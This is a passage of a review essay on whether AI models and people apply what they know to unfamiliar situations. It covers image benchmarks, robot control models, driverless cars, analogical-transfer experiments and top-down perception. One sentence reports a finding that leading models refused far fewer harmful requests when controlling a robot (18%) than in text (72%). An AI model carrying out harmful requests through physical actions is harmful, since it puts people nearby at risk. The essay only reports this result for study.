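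*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model errors on an older set of distorted images, graded by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy. Models usually beat people on the easiest images, while people often did better on heavily blurred ones. No model's errors resembled people's errors as closely as people's errors resembled each other. Models trained on both images and text came closest overall.

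The best models are about as good as people at identifying how an input has been altered. In *DistortBench* (2026), the best of 18 models named the type of distortion correctly in 61.9% of cases. Individual people averaged 60.2%, and a majority vote among them reached 65.7%.

General-purpose systems have a more uneven record. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on reasoning about positions in flat images, just above the human score of 95.8. It scored 77.0 on hard recognition tests, where people scored 98.9, and 23.8 on microscopy and pathology, where people scored 82.0. These benchmarks don't separate unfamiliar tasks from those that are only difficult. In pathology, the systems could often find a cell nucleus but not identify its type, which looks more like missing expertise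 than a failure to apply it.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap two months earlier. In its 85 items, the viewer has to follow a tangled rope, for example, or count irregular patches of land, and a program generates new shapes for every item. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and agents that could write their own image-analysis code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to a failure to keep returning to the image while reasoning. They did not test GPT-6 Astra.

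### Familiar tasks with changed premises

Researchers often test transfer in language models by keeping a task's procedure and changing one of its assumptions. For example, adding 27 and 62 gives 89 in ordinary arithmetic, but 100 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. Someone can do both sums if they understand carrying, but not if they have only absorbed many base-10 sums.

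*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu et al., 2023) tested language models on 11 pairs of tasks, each made up of a usual version and one with changed rules. The changed versions included chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, and programming in a version of Python that counts list positions from one. The researchers also asked separate questions to check whether the models had understood the new rules. GPT-4 and other models of the time often did better than chance on the changed versions, but consistently worse than on the usual ones.

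A similar dispute arose over analogies. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 and university students problems such as "if *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become?" GPT-3 matched or beat the students on most types of problem. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, so that the letter after *l* might be *t*. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse.

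Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the new problems about as well as people did. If they are right, the model could already form the analogy but lacked a reliable way to carry it out.

All these scores come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, so they don't measure the gap at the end of 2026. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes a small, loosely similar test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot. The researchers mirrored the robot's camera images, hid some of its views or added a random displacement, averaging 10 cm, to each movement. The model completed some tasks under every condition. But it could see the result of each attempt and try again, so some successes may have come from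 trial and error rather than from understanding what had changed.

One recent result shows knowledge failing to carry over from text to action. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that six leading models refused 72% of harmful requests in text, but only 18% when they were controlling a real robot.

### Robots in changed surroundings

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and many models succeed more than 95% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for barely visible differences in the objects' starting positions.

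Two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, stopped succeeding at all once objects were moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, because the arm kept reaching for the old position. When a bottle of salad dressing was removed from the scene, a model still closed the gripper where the bottle used to be. It made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. In another test, a model that could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks failed when the two were combined.

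*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of change one at a time. The table gives success rates for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% |
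| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% |

OpenVLA-OFT's tolerance of rewording was a bad sign, because on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always called for the alphabet soup, models tended to go for the soup, and success fell almost to zero. The models had learned to choose a movement based on the scene instead of the instruction.

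Newer models do much better on the same test. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes one that succeeds 98.2% of the time on the original tasks and 87.8% on the altered ones. Its success rate is 96.2% when the robot starts in a new pose, the change that had nearly disabled π0, but only 60.9% when the camera is in a new position. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds 88.1% of the time with image noise but only 9.8% when the camera moves.

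Robot models can also differ in effective robustness. *SWAM* (2026) compares two models trained only on tidy scenes, where they have similar success rates of 88.1% and 89.3%. With unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, the first succeeds 61.6% of the time and the second 48.7%, so choosing by tidy-scene scores would have favored the less robust model.

General-purpose models have recently caught up with these specialised ones on some tests. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, gave demonstrations to GPT-6 Astra and let it direct the robot arm step by step. With no change to its parameters, the model succeeded in 83.5% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, close to the 83.9% reported for π0.5, the successor to π0. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the same model scored above 95% on LIBERO-PRO, where earlier models had often scored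 zero.

The second figure depends heavily on preparation. Before the test, the model studied the available training material for each task and wrote notes, reference movements and small programs for itself. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The notes helped less on tasks that differed more from the material they were based on. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, the model did worst on the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own, where it had to rely on notes from the other groups.

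Zhou, Hou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, given no demonstrations, succeeded in 11.1% of trials on new tasks that need precise rotation and alignment. On real robots it succeeded in 40%. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested the model on eight real robots, also without demonstrations, and reports that success varied widely by task. The model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. On longer navigation and search tasks, one robot succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts.

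One success in those trials would be hard to explain as a memorised movement. The model had to put a flower in a vase, but the vase's mouth was out of view of the camera on the arm holding the flower. The model moved the robot's other arm until the mouth was in view of that arm's camera, and then inserted the flower. Human operators usually look at the scene directly, so their demonstrations rarely include moving a camera to get a better view.

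New homes are a harder test because many things differ from training at once. In *π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence tested mobile robots in homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms, with some failures. Performance improved with more training locations. With about 100, the model performed almost as well as one that had also trained in the test homes.

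General models still do badly on the broadest tests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects results from three benchmarks whose tasks span several domains or require active exploration, and the best success rates range from 16.8% to 23.2%. Few robot benchmarks report a human score, but people routinely do most of these household jobs.

### Driving

Driverless cars provide evidence from ordinary use, on a much larger scale than laboratory tests. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026).

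On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to run on city streets.

The two facts are compatible. An injury rate averages over all the miles driven, most of which are routine, and steady attention helps a lot on routine miles. Like the pedestrian detector that misses every wheelchair user, a car can have a good average and still fail in rare situations. A car that enters a closed road without hitting anything doesn't appear in the injury figures. Entering a closed road doesn't prove poor transfer, since the public facts don't show whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised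 it and responded wrongly. But construction zones were foreseeable, since Madan named them in 2024 as a known difficulty for self-driving cars.

### The case for broader training

Much of this progress came from larger and more varied training data. Some researchers conclude that more of the same will close the rest of the gap. Their argument has four premises:

1. Models fail in unfamiliar situations mainly because nothing similar was in their training data.
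2. More varied data reduces these failures, both by covering more situations and by teaching features that hold across them.
3. When the data are equal, special methods for handling distribution shift add little.
4. Developers can make the data varied enough that the situations still missing rarely matter.

If all four are true, there is little need for a different kind of inference.

CLIP is the best-known evidence that varied training data helps. It differed from ImageNet networks in the number and source of its images, its use of captions and its training objective, so any of these might have made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues varied these factors separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). In one experiment, they recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and used CLIP's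 method to train models on the captioned photographs. Those models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet networks with the same standard accuracy. The diversity of CLIP's training images was the main cause of its robustness, while the captions and training objective contributed little or nothing.

The evidence on special training methods comes largely from DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). In a typical test, a network is trained on photographs, cartoons and paintings, then tested on sketches. Researchers had reported that many methods helped, for instance by penalising features that work in one style but not in another. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these methods on seven collections of images, giving each the same network and the same opportunity for tuning. On average, none beat ordinary training by more than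 one percentage point.

This result justifies scepticism about new training methods. It provides much less evidence about top-down inference, because the methods compared mostly changed how a feedforward network learns, not how it interprets an image afterwards.

Robot experiments suggest that performance also depends on how a system uses what it already knows, which weakens the claim that missing data causes most failures. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) keeps a robot model's parameters fixed and changes its harness, the software that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. On tasks that combine familiar skills in ways not seen in training, the system succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 40.1% for the best alternative.

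*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a similar effect on the RoboDojo benchmark. Working alone, a version of π0.5 trained for the benchmark succeeded 6.9% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed the smaller model's proposed movements before the robot made them, success rose to 25.8%. Neither model had learned anything new, although the combination used more computation.

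How much the situations still missing from training matter depends on the application. An occasional mistake with a strange image does little harm in a photo library. A self-driving car may meet a rare road layout only once in many thousands of trips, but a fleet that gives half a million rides a week will keep meeting such layouts, and one bad response can be enough for a regulator to stop the service.

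### Coverage or transfer

A more basic objection is that broader training may only reduce the number of situations that are new to a model. A student who has studied every past exam will do well if the next one repeats an old question, but that mark doesn't show how the student would handle a new question. Li and colleagues make this point about CLIP, whose success on blurred or stylised images may reflect "a smaller train-test gap" rather than better transfer.

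*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports an experiment in which three versions of a model controlled a real robot of a type that none of them had trained on. The version with the broadest simulated training succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, one with narrower training in 7, and the untrained version in none. Broader training helped, but it had included simulated versions of the two tasks used in the trials, with a different robot, while the narrower training had not. The model transferred its skill to new hardware and from simulation to reality, but the experiment didn't test whether broad training would help with a task the model had never practised.

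Defenders of broad training argue that users want fewer failures and don't care whether a success counts as transfer. They also argue that people benefit from broad experience too. Ilievski and colleagues attribute human generalisation partly to a lifetime of experience and to priors that evolution may have supplied. It would be odd to discount a model's success because it relies on broad experience while praising an adult whose success also relies on it.

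Some gains survive when researchers remove the training examples most similar to the tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?*, removed the web images most like the test images until the rest were no closer to the tests than ImageNet's are, then retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. Models also did well on LAION-C, which uses image alterations designed to be absent from web data.

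Removing close matches still leaves many other drawings in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built a training set of only natural photographs, with no drawings, paintings or other renditions. CLIP models trained on it did much worse on renditions, and the researchers concluded that training on renditions explained a significant part of CLIP's earlier success with them.

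A cleaner experiment would vary coverage and diversity independently, using three training sets of equal size. The first would contain photographs from a narrow range of places, cameras and lighting conditions. The second would contain much more varied photographs but no drawings. The third would be the first set with a small share of its photographs replaced by drawings. Researchers would train the same network on each set and test it on drawings, using effective robustness to allow for differences in ordinary accuracy.

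If the varied photographs improved recognition of drawings, diversity would have increased transfer to something the training never covered. If only the set with drawings did so, the gain would have come from coverage. If both sets helped, comparing their gains would show how much diversity and coverage each contributed. A similar test for robots would repeat the simulation study but leave the two test tasks, and close variants of them, out of the broad training.

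Physical Intelligence ran a similar comparison with π0.5. When its researchers removed ordinary web images and text from the training mixture and kept the robot data, the resulting model was noticeably worse at following instructions about kinds of object that the robot data didn't include. The web data contained such objects but didn't show how to move a robot arm towards them, so the full model must have combined knowledge from the two sources. The full model had still seen those kinds of object in training, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a kind that neither source contained.

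## How flexibly people apply what they know

People are the usual standard for flexible use of knowledge, but they apply what they know inconsistently. They learn some new tasks very quickly and can recognise an object in a few smudges once they know what it is. But they often fail to use a solution they have just memorised unless someone tells them it is relevant.

### Fast learning and long experience

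The main evidence that people apply what they know flexibly is how little practice they need to learn a new task. Most learn to drive in about 20 hours. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compares people with neural networks on Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After the equivalent of 924 hours of practice, an early game-playing network called the DQN scored less than 10% as much as a professional player did after about two hours. Later networks came closer. One eventually reached 83% of the professional's score, but was at only 46% after 231 hours. Two of the researchers watched an expert play for two minutes and then tried the game themselves. Both beat the professional's average within 20 minutes.

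People can also change their goal without relearning the game. Someone who understands Frostbite could try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a few points to avoid embarrassing them. The DQN would need retraining for each new goal.

These networks are a decade old, so their scores no longer show what AI can do. A reviewer also objected to the comparison with people, arguing that the person and the network were doing different tasks because the person had years of related experience and the network had none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine that learns as they do would also need to draw on rich prior knowledge.

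That prior experience is extensive. A 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, more than 100 times as long as the DQN practised. Little of that time involves ice floes, but it teaches people that objects persist and that falling into icy water and approaching polar bears are dangerous. Learner drivers, similarly, have spent years as pedestrians and passengers.

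In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar, without changing the underlying game. Some of these changes increased the time people needed to finish it from about two minutes to more than 20. Much of their speed on the original therefore came from transfer, the application of old knowledge to a new game. But the original graphics made the relevant knowledge easy to find, because people could recognize objects such as ladders.

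### The fortress and the tumour

In a classic series of experiments, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested what happens when a new problem doesn't look like the old one. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, they asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumour that couldn't be operated on. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

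Before they saw this problem, some students read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Many roads led to it, but all had mines that a large force would set off and small groups could pass safely. The general divided the army into small groups and sent them down different roads to arrive at the same time. The small groups correspond to the weak rays, and the fortress to the tumour.

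Of 50 students who read no story, four (8%) thought of using converging rays. Of 47 who read the fortress story and were told to use it, 76% thought of this solution. A story with a similar solution but a less similar problem helped 49% of its readers.

Because of those instructions, the students didn't have to notice for themselves that the story was relevant. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories for what they believed was a test of recall. After a short break they tried the tumour problem, for which only the fortress story was useful. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92%) found the solution. They said nothing about the stories to the other 15, and only three (20%) found the solution. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories.

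Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 details. All 27 students remembered that the roads radiated from the fortress. Since chance decided who received the hint, most of the students without it could presumably have solved the problem with what they remembered, but they didn't apply it.

The two groups were small, at 12 and 15 people, but other experiments have found the same pattern. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint significantly increased the number of analogous solutions. Gick and Holyoak also ran a version with the fortress story alone, in which 41% of students solved the problem unprompted and another 35% solved it after a hint. Some students read the story halfway through their work on the tumour problem, when they might have been expected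 to use it, but they did no better.

A hint reminds people to use what they know, but it also tells them that the answer lies in one of a few stories, which they can check one by one. Someone with a real problem has to search a lifetime of memories without that help. But the experiment may exaggerate the difficulty, because memorising a story for a recall test encourages people to focus on its details rather than its general principle.

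In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) gave some students two stories to compare, to encourage them to extract the principle. The second story might describe firefighters who surround a blaze and all throw their water at once. Comparing the stories made students more likely to solve the tumour problem, both before and after a hint. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) then tested how well this benefit lasted after a delay. The first two rows of the table show the 1980 results, and the rest come from the 1989 experiments.

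| What participants read beforehand | Solved before a hint | Solved in the end |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 8% | no hint given |
| Fortress story | 41% | 76% |
| Two stories, without comparing them | 16% | 74% |
| Two stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
| Two stories, compared, then 30 minutes of another task | 11% | 71% |
| Two stories, compared, then a week's delay | 7% | 47% |

Comparing the stories tripled the number of unprompted solutions but made little difference to the total. It seems to have helped people notice the connection more than work out the solution. The advantage disappeared after participants spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, although most could still use the stories when prompted. Catrambone and Holyoak increased unprompted transfer after a week, but only by using three stories, asking detailed questions about their common structure and rewording the tumour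 problem.

People do much better when the two problems look alike. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, tested psychology students whose textbook explained the tumour problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students were asked how to repair the broken filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser without shattering the glass. With no hint, 81% of them suggested using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10% of students who had used other textbooks. Of the 18 who could still give the solution to the tumour problem, 17 solved the light-bulb problem.

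A laser is more like an X-ray than an army is. Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature of a new problem activates memories that share it, and that a memory comes to mind when enough of these activations add up. Some shared features are structural, such as a target with something fragile around it, and affect which solutions will work. Others are on the surface, such as the type of weapon. In a second experiment, both kinds affected whether people thought of the earlier problem, but structural features mattered more once people knew that it was relevant. People therefore often fail when the surface changes and the principle stays the same, which resembles a network's trouble with distribution shift, but for people a one-sentence hint is usually enough to correct this.

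### Near and far transfer

A success rate of 81% after several days and one of 7% after a week are hard to reconcile if transfer is a single ability that people either have or lack. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that researchers had disagreed about transfer partly because they meant different things by "far". They proposed that a new situation can be near to or far from the original one along six dimensions of context:

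- **Knowledge domain:** from one branch of biology to another, or from science to art.
- **Physical setting:** the same room, or school and the beach.
- **Time:** the same session, or years later.
- **Purpose:** two academic exercises, or an academic exercise and a game.
- **Social setting:** alone both times, or alone and then in a group.
- **Modality:** two written tests, or a lecture and wood carving.

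They also classified what people transfer, which may be a specific procedure or a general principle. Success may mean working faster, making fewer mistakes or choosing a better approach. Memory demands also matter. Sometimes a person only has to carry out a procedure that someone else has selected. At other times, they must recall the possible approaches, recognise which one fits and carry it out.

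The original fortress experiments asked students to apply an idea to a distant subject, but almost nothing else changed, since they read the story and solved the problem on paper in a single session. The task was hard for the uninformed group because of its memory demand, which the hint reduced. The light-bulb problem involved a longer delay but a smaller change of subject. Comparing the two suggests that a delay of a few days matters less than a change of subject, although no single experiment varied these factors independently.

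People can sometimes apply a principle in situations very different from the one where they learned it. Catrambone and Holyoak note that teaching an abstract rule together with examples can produce substantial transfer without prompting. They cite work on statistics by Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, who in one experiment phoned students at home for what was supposedly a survey about sport. Students at the end of a statistics course were more likely to use statistical reasoning in some of their answers than students at the beginning. The call differed from the lessons in setting, purpose and medium, and nobody mentioned statistics.

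Skills don't always transfer between similar tasks either. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) review research on memory training, in which people improve greatly at the task they practise but not at very similar tasks. They propose that skills carry over when two tasks can use the same representations, such as the musical notes common to the flute and the piano, and that exercising the same mental process isn't enough. On this view, someone who practises remembering one kind of list learns about that kind of list but doesn't improve their memory in general.

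### Rules and similarity

Psychologists have argued for decades about what people learn from old cases and apply to new ones. Rule-based theories hold that people infer an explicit condition, such as "food flattened between two pieces of bread" for a sandwich. Similarity-based theories hold that they compare the new case with remembered examples, or with an average of them. As Wu and colleagues explain, rules transfer quickly and combine easily, but work poorly for borderline cases such as an open sandwich. Similarity is flexible, perhaps too flexible, because any two things are alike in some way.

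The best-known result on similarity-based generalisation is Shepard's "universal law of generalisation", under which the chance that people treat a new item like a familiar one falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. If one step away halves the chance, two steps reduce it to a quarter. Distance here means how different the items seem to people, which can differ from how far apart they are physically. For example, two notes an octave apart differ greatly in frequency, but people hear them as alike and generalise readily from one to the other.

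People seem to use both methods. According to Thalmann and Schulz, people tend to start with a simple rule and shift towards remembered examples as they see more of them. Their preference for simple rules can be a handicap. In one experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe, people and rats learned categories that depended on two features at once, so no simple rule separated them. Both species learned the training items equally well, but on new items people's performance dropped substantially, while the rats did about as well as before. People also tend to approximate a quadratic curve with a straight line, much like the networks that continued *x*² as a line beyond their training data.

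But people can use simple rules to generalise well beyond the examples they have seen. In another experiment, participants practised two patterns separately, one steadily rising and one repeating, and could then predict the sum of the two on their first attempt.

Bayesian models combine the two accounts. A learner considers many possible rules, called hypotheses, and weighs each by how well it explains the examples. If the examples come from within the category, a narrow hypothesis explains them better than a broad one. For *n* examples that all fit a hypothesis *h*, the likelihood is:

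p(examples | *h*) = 1 / |*h*|ⁿ

Here |*h*| is the number of cases the hypothesis covers. Suppose a visitor wants to know which buses go to the airport and considers only two hypotheses, "numbers 1 to 10" and "numbers 1 to 100", which seem equally likely at first. A local mentions the 7 as an example. Its likelihood is 1/10 under the narrow hypothesis and 1/100 under the broad one, so the probability of the narrow one rises to about 91%. The chance that the 40 goes to the airport is the remaining 9%. If the local also mentions the 3 and the 9, the likelihoods of the three examples together are 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, and the chance for the 40 falls to about 0.1%.

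With many overlapping ranges instead of two, the probability declines smoothly as bus numbers get further from the examples. A calculation over rules can therefore produce the gradual pattern that similarity theories predict. But a realistic set of hypotheses is far too large to check one by one, and Wu and colleagues consider how people manage with limited mental resources an open question.

None of these theories explains by itself how people decide which features matter, and that can depend on context. Ilievski and colleagues mention the linguist William Labov's finding that people may call the same vessel a cup, a bowl or a vase, depending on whether they imagine soup or flowers in it.

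### When expectations change what people see and hear

Calling a vessel a vase needn't change how it looks, but in other cases the right expectation seems to change perception itself. Two-tone images, which are photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white, are a striking example. At first, many viewers see only blotches. After looking at the original photograph, they see a dog or a face in the same blotches, and usually go on seeing it. They already knew what dogs and faces look like but, as in the tumour experiments, they needed a cue to apply that knowledge.

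Brain scans support these reports. Hsieh, Vul and Kanwisher (2010), in *Recognition Alters the Spatial Pattern of fMRI Activation in Early Retinotopic Cortex*, scanned people before and after they saw the original photographs. Once people could recognise a two-tone image, the activity it produced in early visual areas became more like the activity produced by the photograph. The ability takes time to develop, though. Yoon, Winawer and colleagues (2007), in *Striking Deficiency in Top-Down Perceptual Reorganization of Two-Tone Images in Preschool Children*, found that young children often couldn't recognise a two-tone image even after seeing the photograph.

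Speech provides similar evidence. In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds*, Warren (1970) replaced the first "s" of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence with a cough. Of 20 listeners, 19 said that no speech sound was missing, and the remaining listener named the wrong sound. When Warren left a silent gap instead, listeners noticed it easily.

Perhaps the listeners didn't really hear an "s" and only assumed that there must have been one. Samuel (1981) designed an experiment to separate the two possibilities in *Phonemic restoration*. In some recordings noise replaced a speech sound, and in others it merely covered the sound. Listeners had to judge whether each word was intact. If the brain fills in the missing sound, the two kinds of recording should be hard to tell apart. A standard measure of how well people can tell them apart is:

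d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the proportion of intact words that listeners call intact, F is the proportion of words with a missing sound that they also call intact, and z converts each proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. If H is 80% and F is 50%, d′ is 0.84. If F rises to 74% while H stays at 80%, d′ drops to 0.20, because the damaged words now sound almost intact. If instead H rises to 89% and F to 65%, d′ is still 0.84. In that case listeners say "intact" more readily but can distinguish the recordings as well as before.

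Samuel asked listeners to distinguish recordings in which noise replaced a speech sound from recordings in which noise was added to it. They were worse at this with real words than with invented ones, so knowing a word seems to fill in its missing sound. A helpful sentence mainly made them more likely to answer "intact", whether or not the sound was there. Some, but not all, of what looks like top-down hearing is therefore guesswork.

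Scenes can also help people identify objects. In *Visual objects in context* (2004), Bar shows a blurred shape that looks like a hairdryer in a bathroom and a drill in a workshop. Oliva and Torralba (2007), in *The role of context in object recognition*, use a blurred street in which one blob looks like a car and the same blob, turned by 90 degrees, looks like a pedestrian. People identify the blobs from their position and orientation in the scene, much as they use neighbouring characters to tell whether a shape is a B or a 13. Bar proposes that the brain quickly extracts a coarse version of the image, uses it to guess the setting and likely objects, and then combines those guesses with slower, more detailed analysis.

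### Firestone and Scholl's objections

In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) argued that people's thoughts do not change what they see. They examined a large body of research in which beliefs, desires, emotions or language supposedly altered vision, and found none of it convincing. They accept that the visual system makes its own assumptions, such as that light comes from above, but deny that a person's beliefs or wishes can change its output.

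Their objections rest on six common mistakes, several of which they demonstrated by rerunning experiments:

- **Testing only where an effect should appear.** In one experiment, people who had recalled a bad deed rated the room as darker. Firestone and Scholl asked for the rating in patches of grey instead of numbers. If everything really looked darker, the patches would too, and the difference should cancel out. It didn't, so the room probably hadn't looked darker.
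- **Confusing perception with judgement.** People may say that an object looks expensive or far away because of what they conclude about it.
- **Ignoring what participants think the experimenter wants.** People with a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper, but not when the researchers gave them a plausible reason for the backpack.
- **Overlooking simple visual differences.** In a study of racial stereotypes, faces that supposedly looked darker because of their race still looked darker when blurring had made the race hard to recognise.
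- **Overlooking attention.** Concentrating on one part of an ambiguous drawing can change how it looks, but so can moving one's eyes, and nobody regards that as thought altering vision.
- **Confusing seeing with recognising.** Recognition also requires memory, so an expectation may speed up the memory search and leave the visual input as it was.

Lupyan (2016) replied in *Not even wrong* that attention is one way knowledge changes perception, so an effect that involves attention can still be an effect of knowledge on perception. This is partly a dispute about definitions. If knowing that a picture contains a dog changes which edges the visual system groups together, some researchers will call that attention and others top-down perception.

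Most of the objections don't apply to two-tone images. The patches are identical before and after people recognise the objects, so simple visual differences can't explain the effect. In *Prior object-knowledge sharpens properties of early visual feature-detectors*, Teufel, Dakin and Fletcher (2018) measured how well participants could detect faint edges in two-tone images, instead of relying on what they said they saw. Once participants recognised the objects, their vision became more finely tuned to the objects' edges, and cues to spatial attention couldn't account for the change. It may still not be an effect of belief, because participants had usually seen the photograph, and a visual memory of it may be enough to produce the change.

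Firestone and Scholl wrote about vision, but the same tests apply to speech. Samuel designed his method to remove response bias, and with it he still found an effect of knowing a word but little effect of sentence context. Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2000) still argued in *Merging information in speech recognition* that feedback from words to sounds is never necessary, because a listener could combine the two kinds of information at a later stage. Samuel had already found evidence against this in *Lexical activation produces potent phonemic percepts* (1997). Hearing a consonant repeatedly makes people less likely to hear it in ambiguous sounds, and he found that consonants which listeners had only filled in could have the same effect.

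The scene effects are the most open to doubt, because they nearly always depend on recognition. *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* (Hollingworth and Henderson, 1998) argued that participants in earlier experiments had guessed objects that suited the scene. When participants had to choose between two objects that suited it equally well, the advantage of a consistent scene disappeared. But those objects were clear drawings, and context should matter more when the object is ambiguous. *Interaction between Scene and Object Processing Revealed by Human fMRI and MEG Decoding* (Brandman and Peelen, 2017) tested degraded objects. The scene made activity in visual areas more informative about what kind of object was present, but not until about a third of a second after the picture appeared. By then, the brain could have guessed the object and adjusted its visual activity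 to match.

It may not matter where perception ends and judgement begins when people recognise things in unfamiliar conditions. A driver who identifies a blur at the kerb as a pedestrian can brake in time, even if the blur looks no sharper than before. The risk of error is the same either way, because a strong expectation can supply details that aren't there. Warren's listeners understood the sentence, but they were sure they had heard a sound he had cut out.

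## Projection, or fitting a concept to data from the top down

Someone who knows that a two-tone image contains a dog can find the dog's ears and legs among the blotches. In *Projection* (2021, revised 2022), the computer scientist Frank Guerin argues that machines need this kind of inference to apply what they know. A system would start from its description of a concept and look for pieces of data that could serve as the concept's parts. The concept could be an animal in a picture, a tool, a physical skill or a figure of speech.

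### Where the idea comes from

Guerin traces the idea to several earlier thinkers. In the nineteenth century, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described seeing as unconscious inference, in which the mind works out what must have caused the incomplete signals from the eyes. The psychologist Richard Gregory later compared perceptions to scientific hypotheses, because both go beyond the evidence and can be wrong.

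Bipin Indurkhya and Douglas Hofstadter were more interested in how people use old concepts in new situations. Indurkhya, who studies metaphor, describes projection as imposing a concept's structure on the thing one is trying to understand. A person who thinks of an argument as a battle, for example, starts to notice attacks and retreats. Hofstadter holds that analogy is central to all thinking. He and his students built programs to solve letter puzzles much like those researchers later gave to GPT-3. When such a program found that one letter followed another in the alphabet, it became more likely to look for the same relation elsewhere in the puzzle.

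### Choosing parts by their place in the whole

Guerin defines a model of a concept as having several levels of elements. Each element is a set of parts with a scoring function that measures how well a candidate set of parts fits. In a simple model of a face, the lowest level contains the eyes, nose and mouth, and each one's scoring function measures how much a patch of the image looks like it. The next level contains the face, whose score depends on how well the eyes, nose and mouth are positioned relative to each other.

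An interpretation maps the data to the lowest level, for example "this patch is the left eye and that one is the mouth". Projection is any use of higher-level scores to help choose the parts at a lower level.

Suppose a program has found two eyes and a nose in a dim photograph, and either of two dark blobs could be the mouth.

| | Looks like a mouth | Is in the right place | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
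| First blob | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Second blob | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

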